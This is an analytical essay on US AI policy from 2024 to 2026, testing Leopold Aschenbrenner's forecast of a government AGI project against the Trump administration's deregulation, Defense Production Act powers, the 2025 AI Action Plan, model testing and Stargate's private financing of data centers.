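# Private-led US AI strategy, 2024 to 2026, and the forecast of a government AGI project

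## The forecast of a government AGI project and the argument against it

Private companies build the most capable AI systems in the United States and pay for most of the work with private money. The second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, made it policy to keep things that way. It cut federal rules on AI, encouraged companies to finance their own data centers and set out to stop states from writing AI laws. This strategy runs against a June 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the federal government would be running a project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Many people took the deregulation as a sign that he was wrong. In 2026, however, the same administration began to hold back new models, punished a company that refused its terms and discussed public shareholdings in AI firms, which made the evidence against his forecast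 less clear.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though writers define it differently. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) takes Aschenbrenner to mean AI that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Others reserve the term for systems that would outperform the smartest people at every task. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than any human. Aschenbrenner expects it soon after AGI because he thinks AGI systems will take over AI research and speed it up enormously, which he calls an intelligence explosion. The frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

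Nationalization happens when the state takes ownership or direct command of a company. The essay *Soft Nationalization* named a milder arrangement, in which a lab keeps its private owners while the state gains growing control over it through contracts, rules, access rights and pressure. A government AGI project is a national effort to build AGI that the state directs, whoever formally owns the companies. Such a project does not require nationalization, and soft nationalization does not automatically create one, since a lab can be under government control in many areas and still choose its own research.

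### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University in 2021, at nineteen, and later joined the OpenAI team that worked on controlling superintelligent systems. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his own account, reported in The New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated that as a leak. He then founded an AGI investment fund and released a 165-page essay alongside it. He therefore has a financial stake in rapid AI progress, though not obviously in the government taking charge of it.

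Aschenbrenner makes the forecast in *IV. The Project*, the fourth chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He offers it mainly as a prediction and expects it to come true under any administration. He writes that he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in technology.

Aschenbrenner expects that by 2025 or 2026 AI will bring the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, he expects labs to train models on clusters of chips that cost over $100 billion, and AI agents to start automating software engineering and other office jobs on a wide scale. At some point a model gives the first frightening demonstration of its abilities, perhaps by helping novices make biological weapons or by breaking into critical systems unaided. China may launch a formidable effort of its own. US officials may also discover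 that Chinese spies have infiltrated American labs, which Aschenbrenner thinks is fairly likely to be a major part of the trigger for a government project. Scientists, executives and officials come to believe that AGI is close. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns somber, and people in the Pentagon and Congress begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.

Aschenbrenner calls the government effort The Project and expects it to be under way "by late 26/27/28". In his forecast, the leading labs merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and his precedent is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. The United States forms a coalition of democracies with Britain, the home of DeepMind; Japan and South Korea, for their place in the chip supply chain; and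 the NATO allies. He models the coalition on the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on nuclear weapons. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster is built at record speed. He expects the intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence in 2030.

Aschenbrenner expects Washington to go beyond regulation because he doubts that rules could keep pace with a technology that changes from week to week. His main argument is that no private company could withstand the full force of Chinese intelligence, and that whoever steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) has the system itself. He considers this sufficient reason for a government project. He also argues that a country that puts its army under elected leaders will not leave a more powerful weapon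 to a chief executive, and that labs in commercial competition will not voluntarily slow down when safety requires it.

These are reasons why the government ought to act. To predict that it will act, Aschenbrenner also needs officials to see matters as he does, and he mostly expresses confidence that they will. He cites two precedents. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. The government moved more slowly on the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, it set up a committee on uranium, which gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research after months of delay. The British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months, and the full-scale effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner expects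 the government to be similarly late and clumsy over AI. His forecast therefore includes a long period in which Washington does very little, which limits how much such a period can count against it.

He also leaves the Project's form open, writing that it "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", though it might. The labs' relationship with the Defense Department could resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that design and build weapons for the government. Or the cloud computing companies, the labs and the government could set up a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts. In a footnote he calls his main version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Once the dangerous period has passed, he expects companies to pursue civilian uses privately,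 much as Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to develop the 707 airliner.

This description is loose. If any close tie between a lab and the Pentagon counted as The Project, the forecast could hardly be wrong. But Aschenbrenner makes one firm claim, that the government will be "at the helm" one way or another. A lab that sells to the military but sets its own course would not fulfill the forecast.

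### What the Defense Production Act allows

To lead an AGI project, the government would need legal power over the labs, or enough money to get them to join. The most readily available law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to prioritize or supply what national defense needs. It is not a nationalization law. The original Act included powers to requisition property and to control wages, prices and labor disputes, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, points out that Congress let those powers lapse in 1953.

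*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three parts of the Defense Production Act that remain in force. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III uses loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things the military needs. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions, including the authority to form voluntary agreements with industry. That authority is the closest the Act comes to Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" merger.

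The government has used the Defense Production Act in AI mainly to get information. President Biden relied on it in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not make companies run any particular test, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

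Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a centralized project is likely or wise, also sketches how the Act might produce one. The president would compel the labs to accept government contracts as necessary for national defense. He would then use the Act's power over the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities to reserve advanced computing for that work. Nobody outside the project could then train a frontier model, so the government would have a near-ban on private competitors without buying any shares. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, but its feasibility remains in dispute, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

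The statute poses obstacles. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Funding is the clearer obstacle, because a president could perhaps use the law to conscript the labs but not to finance The Project. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, a steep rise but still a tiny fraction of the trillions in the forecast. Title III purchases and subsidies worth more than $50 million for any one shortfall also need an act of Congress.

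The powers are also temporary. They lapsed for a time in the autumn of 2025 and were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moves the date to December 11. The president signed the bill in early September, GovConWire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The committee in charge approved it 41 to 0 in April. Because presidents declare national emergencies themselves, a determined president could still use Title I, though the new condition would slow him down.

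### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, an official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, proposed a similar idea to Congress. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, sent to congressional leaders on November 19, 2024, is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defines AGI more strictly than most, as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

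They propose that Congress take two steps. The first is to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, with funding to match. The second is to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority grade under the rules that carry out Title I of the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill a DX order before their other orders.

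The recommendation came first among the ten, out of 32, that the commissioners judged most important. All twelve commissioners, chosen by the leaders of both parties in both houses of Congress, voted for the report. But the Commission only gives advice. Congress created it in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China and, in the words of its *About Us* page, "to provide recommendations, where appropriate". It cannot spend money on AI or give orders to agencies, and Congress was free to ignore the recommendation.

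The commissioners' proposal was also less drastic than its name suggests. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said the work would have to run through "contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program both relied on contracts with industry, as Kuiken pointed out, but the Army directed the first and NASA the second. The government can use a contract to buy a finished product from a company that makes its own decisions, or to have the company carry out a plan that officials have drawn up. The Commission did not choose between the two. The steps it lists do not include a merger of the labs or a secure site for their researchers.

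The next day, the proposal drew an objection from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to AGI. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) called such a race a suicide race, arguing that nobody knows how to control a system that can improve and copy itself. He urged the government to build narrower "Tool AI" for industry, science and defense. His argument bears on whether the project would be wise more than on whether it will happen, but it raises a possibility that the forecast omits. Officials who came to share Tegmark's fears might take control of the labs to slow them down, and the country would then have strong state control without a race to build AGI.

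*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might set up and secure a national effort, cites the Commission's recommendation as a sign of growing calls for deeper state involvement and credits Aschenbrenner's essay with bringing the idea of a government project into the mainstream. By early 2025, such a project had advocates in Washington but lacked the administration's support. When Axios interviewed the commissioners that February, it described a White House and a Congress with little interest in regulating AI.

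### The argument from deregulation

People who doubt the forecast usually start from that preference. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows.

1. Washington chose deregulation, private money and a single light federal rule in place of many state laws.
2. Governments tend to keep to choices of this kind.
3. So a state project to build AGI by 2028 is unlikely.

The argument from deregulation is about how the government will respond, and it is compatible with Aschenbrenner's whole technical forecast. Kannegieter, writing two months after the essay appeared, instead doubted that AGI would arrive as soon as Aschenbrenner predicted. Without the prospect of AGI, Washington would have nothing to react to.

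Orders, budgets and contracts can establish whether the first premise is true, at least for 2025. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and there are decent reasons to believe it. Investors commit money on the strength of a policy and then lobby to preserve it, and officials who have announced a course dislike reversing it. The industry's size also makes a takeover harder. *Soft Nationalization* puts private funding for frontier AI at more than $1 trillion and the people involved in the tens of thousands, quite unlike nuclear research in 1941, and judges that a government consolidation of the labs is unlikely on legal, political and practical grounds. But it still expects state control to grow, one policy lever at a time, so it supports the argument's conclusion but not the idea that Washington will stay out.

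*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points to the history of other technologies that armies depend on, including electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet. For most of these, the government remained a customer, and often not the largest, because taking over a whole industry is expensive and national security does not require it. Computing and the internet are weaker examples, since the American military paid for much of the early work on both and later handed the results to private industry, which is close to the order of events that Aschenbrenner predicts. Still, the list shows that military importance alone seldom leads to a state takeover. Aschenbrenner would answer that none of these technologies made a lead of a few months decisive in war, as he believes superintelligence will. Much of the disagreement is about whether AGI is more like electricity or the atomic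 bomb, and the outcome will depend more on what officials believe about this than on whether they are right.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, challenges the second premise more directly. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four possible futures, including a "Light-Touch" world much like the present and a "US National Project" modeled partly on Aschenbrenner's writing. Barnett and Scher say they have seen no credible account of how the light-touch arrangement could stay stable in the long run, since governments will want more say as AI grows in military and economic importance. Their preference for a halt gives them a motive to find the status quo untenable, and "the long run" could easily extend past 2028. In their scheme, an unstable status quo could also give way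 to an international halt instead of a national project.

The premise probably describes ordinary times quite well, but Aschenbrenner's whole forecast sequence depends on a shock comparable to his example of Covid, when governments dropped their habits within weeks. Washington's behavior in 2025 is weaker evidence about how it would respond to such a shock than its behavior after a model has frightened people in power would be.

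The argument also has a gap, because its conclusion follows from the first two premises only if the private-led strategy and a government AGI project exclude each other. The strategy does exclude outright nationalization, but it need not exclude a project on the Boeing model, in which officials could decide what the labs build while private shareholders still owned the labs and private lenders still paid for data centers. Even replacing fifty state rules with a single federal one moves authority over AI toward Washington, however light the federal rule is at first.

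### Five questions for each part of the strategy

If the private-led strategy and a government project can overlap, asking whether the United States has nationalized its AI labs will not reveal much. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in the Cairo Review, warns that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. The article draws on the Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026, in which the government fought a lab over military use without owning any of it. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, complains that Washington is becoming military partner, subsidizer, regulator, customer and shareholder all at once, and that deregulation no longer applies to the most advanced AI. The institute opposes government involvement in industry on principle, so its claims of nationalization should be discounted somewhat. But the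 roles it lists are distinct, and a government can take on one without the rest.

Five questions keep them apart. The table gives the answers for a purely private-led strategy, for the Commission's program and for Aschenbrenner's Project.

| Question | Private-led strategy | The Commission's program | Aschenbrenner's Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the labs? | Private investors | Private investors | Probably private investors, perhaps in a joint venture with the state |
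| Who pays? | Investors and customers | Congress, through multiyear contracts | Congress, with trillions for chips and power |
| Who directs the research? | The labs | Left open | The government |
| Who can stop a release? | The labs | Left open | The government |
| Who gets first use? | The labs and their customers | Probably the government | The military and intelligence agencies, with civilian uses later |

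The ownership row barely changes from left to right, so who owns the companies is a poor test of the forecast. The power to stop a release is a better sign of state control, but a government can have that power without directing development. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep a medicine off the market without telling anyone which medicines to invent. Early access for the military may mean only that the military is a favored customer. A government that pays for research can attach instructions to the money or leave the researchers alone.

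Whether a government AGI project exists therefore depends on who directs the research, which will be the hardest of the five questions for outsiders to answer. Company filings show ownership and budgets show public money, but labs keep their research plans secret, and an official can change those plans with a private phone call.

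## Deregulation and the 2025 AI Action Plan

By 2024 the federal government had begun to collect information about frontier labs' research, but it did not direct that research. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the labs to report their largest training runs. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office, six months before his advisers published their plan for deregulating AI.

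### Federal policy in 2024

In section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023), Biden told the commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act to require ongoing reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected both from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous behavior out of a model.

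The threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, presumably because a much smaller model can be dangerous in biology. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center and with fast enough links between the machines, also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. The government would therefore have known which companies were training frontier models and where else someone could train one.

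Biden used another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign customers. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who rented their computers to train a large AI model that could be used for hacking.

None of this gave officials the power to stop a training run or change its purpose, though a government would need to know where AI was being developed before it could take over that development. The Cairo Review treats mandatory reporting as the first stage of a gradual increase in state control, and argues that Biden's order made it normal to regard frontier models and large clusters as more than private property.

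A year later Biden set out how the military and the intelligence agencies should deal with the labs, in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), known as NSM-25. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, the labs' main contact in government. It gave the institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The National Security Agency would develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear risks. If testers found a serious danger, the institute would tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but it could not forbid the release.

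The memorandum also required the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence to form a working group on AI procurement, partly so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. Agencies planning new computing facilities had to consider whether they needed to run large AI models there. Biden acknowledged that the recent shift in AI had "occurred mostly outside of Government", and he did not propose moving AI development into government. The labs would build the models, and the government would test them, buy them and help protect them from spies.

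Biden's policy was therefore also private-led, which limits what the events of 2025 can show. Trump removed a reporting requirement, but he did not end government direction of frontier research, because there had never been any.

### The reversal

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, along with other Biden orders. He did so through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

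Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump addressed what agencies had already done under it by issuing Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review all of those actions and identify any that might obstruct the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions the advisers identified, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed, and offer exemptions until the changes were final. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

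Trump ended the companies' reporting duty at once, but he did not rescind Biden's national security memorandum until June 5, 2026, more than sixteen months after he revoked Executive Order 14110. The memorandum set rules for military and intelligence use of AI, and it clearly fell within the review because Biden had issued it to carry out a section of that order. Agencies may have ignored or altered parts of it before Trump rescinded it.

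In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganized the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The six tasks he gave it, listed in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), overlap heavily with the institute's old ones, although the new name suggested that it would promote the industry instead of checking it. CAISI would be the industry's main contact for testing, sign voluntary agreements with AI companies and evaluate national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, coordinate evaluations with other agencies and help write guidelines and standards.

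Lutnick's list omits discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, which Biden's memorandum had allowed the institute's tests to cover. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. The security testing he kept matters more for the forecast of a government project, because a government on its way to taking charge of the labs would want people who can measure what a new model could do in a cyberattack, but would have little use for an office that checks chatbots for bias.

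### The Plan's instructions

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, six months after Trump ordered it. The public sent in more than 10,000 comments before the plan was drafted. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting and oversees the follow-up. The text, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three pillars. Pillar I, on speeding up AI innovation, covers regulation, research, adoption by business and government, and the military. Pillar II covers building data centers, power supply and chip factories. Pillar III covers diplomacy and security, including exports to allies, controls on chips for China, and the testing of frontier models.

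GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* repeats the usual count of more than 90 policy actions in the 2025 AI Action Plan. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the follow-up, counts 103, though not all are distinct, since an instruction to build and maintain national security evaluations appears twice in the same words.

The plan begins with deregulation. The science office is to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI. The budget office is to work with every agency to find and revise or repeal such rules, along with guidance documents, policy statements and interagency agreements. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is to review the investigations opened under Biden and seek to change or cancel past orders and settlements that unduly burden AI innovation. The National Institute of Standards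 and Technology is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Other entries aim at environmental permits for data centers and at states with burdensome AI laws.

These instructions are broad, but none mentions a federal rule on training frontier models, because no such rule remained. They mostly target laws on other subjects, such as clean water or consumer fraud, that also affect AI companies.

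The 2025 AI Action Plan says that whether to release an open model, which anyone can download and modify, or a closed one is "fundamentally up to the developer". The sentence comes in a passage encouraging companies to publish open models, so it doesn't amount to a general promise never to interfere. Still, it is the Plan's clearest statement that the labs are in charge.

Although Pillar I cuts regulation, it also gives the White House some influence over the content of AI models through federal purchasing. Under the Plan, federal agencies should sign contracts only with developers whose language models are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". Companies don't have to sell to the government, but those that want to must satisfy officials that their models meet this standard.

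### From instruction to agency act

The Plan is a list of recommendations, each of which takes effect only if someone with legal authority acts on it. Most are assigned to a lead agency, but hardly any have a deadline or funding.

The president can act on the Plan's recommendations by executive order. Trump signed three orders on the day of the Plan's release, covering ideological neutrality in the models that agencies buy, exports of American AI, and data center permits. Agencies can also use powers and money they already have. The National Science Foundation followed a recommendation on automated laboratories by offering grants of up to $100 million, and the program later grew to about $400 million. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, set up agreements that let agencies buy commercial AI. The Wilson Center counts this among the clearest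 results in Pillar I.

Repealing a binding regulation takes longer, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and be ready to defend the result in court. The science office asked the public for examples of harmful rules in September 2025, which started the review but did not repeal anything. Other recommendations require an appropriation from Congress or the consent of private companies. The Plan recommended that the government help create a financial market where small firms could buy computing time in advance, as traders buy oil or wheat. No such federal market existed by August 2026. That month the chipmaker Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to create private financing platforms for computing.

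As of August 27, 2026, the Wilson Center judged that the administration had completed seven of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and started nine. It could not verify the other 33 from public information. To count a recommendation as completed, an agency only had to produce a public administrative output, such as a guidance document. Progress was greatest on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document, and weaker on those that required building something, finding money or getting companies and foreign governments to agree.

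A reader who treats the deregulatory entries as accomplished facts will overestimate how far Washington withdrew, and one who does the same with the military entries will infer a state takeover from what may be only a paragraph of text. The one-third of entries that cannot be verified are a particular problem in the military case, because the Pentagon may be carrying them out in secret.

### Testing frontier models

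The Plan gives CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI is to do this "in partnership with frontier AI developers", which leaves a company free to refuse. The stated reason for the evaluations is that foreign adversaries are likely to soon have models with the same dangers as American ones.

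Officials have carried out this provision more fully than the other security measures. CAISI has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With Britain's AI Security Institute, it also published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. Its work on American models is harder to follow. CAISI's parent agency had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these did not provide for public transparency and left out some frontier companies. The Cairo Review reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since joined, and that the Commerce Department posted an announcement of this but soon took it down. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's findings when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure.

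A testing office can support a light-touch policy by reassuring officials that they don't need to intervene, or it can help prepare for a stricter policy. Trump moved toward the second use in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release.

### High-security data centers

One heading in Pillar II calls for "High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". These centers must withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments, and they resemble the secure site that Aschenbrenner forecast out of the same concern. The plan recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others write technical standards for the centers and that agencies make more use of classified computing systems, but none of the recommendations under the heading involve building anything.

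The Plan's secure sites also have a different purpose from Aschenbrenner's. He wants a highly secure site because he expects researchers to build superintelligence there, while the Plan's sites are meant for agencies to run finished models on secret data. A lab could train a model at an ordinary commercial site, sell a copy to an intelligence agency and keep complete control of its research.

Officials have made some progress. The National Institute of Standards and Technology issued an initial draft that describes threats to AI data centers and offers basic recommendations. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, opened its first agency-wide cloud system approved for secret nuclear data.

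In June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to write a roadmap that should include commissioning advanced, high-security computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". That wording could cover training as well as use, and it is closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than anything in the Plan. But the roadmap is only a plan, and the facilities depend on funding from Congress.

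Aschenbrenner's main reason for a government project is the threat of Chinese spies. The Plan offers a much milder remedy, in which the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies help the labs protect themselves against hackers and disloyal insiders. Trump's 2026 memorandum made this more concrete by directing agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. The help could include vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats and strengthening the physical security of data centers. The best argument for a government project will be much weaker if these measures work, but if spies steal a leading model anyway, officials will have seen the milder remedy fail.

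### Emergency access to computing

The Plan comes closest to state control in its section on the Defense Department. The department is to seek agreements with cloud companies and other owners of computing infrastructure that "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The stated aim is to let the military make full use of AI in a major war.

The Plan only recommends that the Pentagon negotiate for priority access to cloud computing, although Defense One (2025) reported that the Plan grants this access. Under such an agreement, a cloud company would promise in advance to put military work ahead of other customers' work in an emergency. If the agreement covered the clusters on which labs train their models, the Pentagon could displace a lab's training run without owning a share in the lab or having any contract with it.

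There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has signed such agreements, and the Wilson Center mentions none in its account of the Plan's first year. But the terms could well be classified, so the lack of public evidence shows little about whether any were signed.

The government can also act without a company's consent under Title I of the Defense Production Act. President Obama's Executive Order 13603 specifies which agencies may use the Act's powers. The law firm Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) stresses that this is a standing arrangement rather than an emergency measure, so officials know who is responsible before a crisis begins.

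Trump amended this arrangement in March 2026 and again in September. One change, in the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), sends energy disputes between cabinet secretaries to the National Energy Dominance Council, and also to the National Security Council if they involve military operations or defense infrastructure. The change is administrative and does not mention AI labs. But Trump has kept the Act usable even though he ended Biden's use of it on AI companies, and the Plan lists Title III of the Act as one way to fund new manufacturing technology, including drones and robots.

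An emergency agreement would still fall short of a government AGI project. The military could claim half of a company's chips during a war without directing what its researchers build. For the forecast to come true, officials would have to direct development, probably before any war begins, and the Plan does not provide for that.

### Does the Plan rule out a state project?

The Plan's deregulation does not imply that there will be no state project, because a government can loosen regulation and still take control of a lab. Most of the rules that the White House wanted to remove govern what companies owe to consumers, neighbors and job applicants. Military command over a lab would come through contracts, the Defense Production Act or a new law, and repealing a water permit does not affect any of these. A government that wanted a giant computing cluster built quickly for its own use would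 have good reason to relax the same environmental rules.

The military documents contain better evidence against a government AGI project. In the 2026 memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for making the armed forces dependent on single vendors and orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several. The merger of leading labs that Aschenbrenner forecasts would create that same dependence. Agencies may develop their own AI when commercial products don't meet security or mission needs, but they would normally buy and adapt commercial ones. This is consistent with a government that intends to remain a customer, though a demanding one. However, Trump also ordered a classified annex, so the public text is not the whole policy.

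In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, testified to the congressional committee that oversees federal research. He said the Plan's main aims were to remove barriers to innovation, secure energy dominance and export American technology. He did not ask the committee for a government AGI project.

Yet the July 2025 Plan is consistent with Aschenbrenner's forecast, since he expected Washington to do little before 2026. It would have fit his forecast less well if it had followed a frightening demonstration and still left AI development to the labs.

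The end of compulsory reporting counts somewhat more against the forecast. Officials who do not know what the labs are training will be slower to take charge of it, which makes an early, orderly takeover less likely, and a project by 2027 or 2028 leaves little time to catch up. But The Cairo Review lists, among the triggers for a state takeover, a training run or a jump in ability that the government discovers too late, so ending the reporting may also have made a late, panicked takeover more likely.

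The Plan is also easy to reverse. Executive Order 14110, the most ambitious federal AI policy of its time, lasted less than fifteen months before a new president revoked it. The Plan has even less legal force because it consists only of recommendations, and the administration that wrote it can depart from it without revoking anything.

Within a year of publishing the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had shifted its emphasis from the Plan's deregulation to its security measures. Some tasks in Executive Order 14409 resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked, as the Congressional Research Service notes, although the new review of models is voluntary. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the White House's response to security weaknesses had "veered from" the Plan and was unsettling markets. Fudan University's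 *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes Trump's security memorandum as a turn away from deregulation. That exaggerates the break, because the Plan already included testing, secure computing and partnerships with industry.

A president can revive reporting or ask for tests by executive order, but cannot finance The Project that way. The Plan's weakness as a commitment therefore makes tighter federal control of private labs much easier to imagine, but adds much less to the prospect of a publicly funded project.

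## Stargate and the private financing of computing

Private investors have so far supplied the kind of money that Aschenbrenner expected Congress to appropriate. Their best-known venture is Stargate, a program to build data centers for OpenAI. Its backers announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, but the federal government was not an investor.

### Who owns the sites and who pays

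OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the American cloud and software company Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, became chairman.

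According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), the shareholders expected outside lenders to provide part of the first $100 billion, and SoftBank was to raise those loans.

Stargate soon became a name for a group of projects with different owners. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe put up the buildings. Oracle leases the site from Crusoe, according to DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project*. Oracle also owns the chips inside. OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing, so it decides what the machines work on without owning them or the buildings.

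OpenAI uses this arrangement because its credit is weaker than Oracle's. After the announcement, OpenAI's staff toured the country looking for sites where the company could build for itself, according to Longport's *A year after the White House press conference*. Executives then found that the financing would be expensive, and that it was much cheaper to have a tenant with better credit, such as Oracle, sign the lease and sublet to OpenAI. But Oracle then has to pay the landlord even if OpenAI stops paying Oracle.

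### Announced and built

The research institute Epoch AI tracks data centers through satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. Its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites with a total planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts, about as much power as New York City uses at its peak. The table adds later reports where they exist.

| Site | Developer | Owner of the chips | Planned gigawatts | Progress |
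|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 | 0.3 operating in April 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 | Well under construction in October 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 | Under construction in September 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank | 1.2 | Nothing online in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 | Foundation work in early 2026 |
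| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 | Foundation work in early 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 | Some land cleared in early 2026 |

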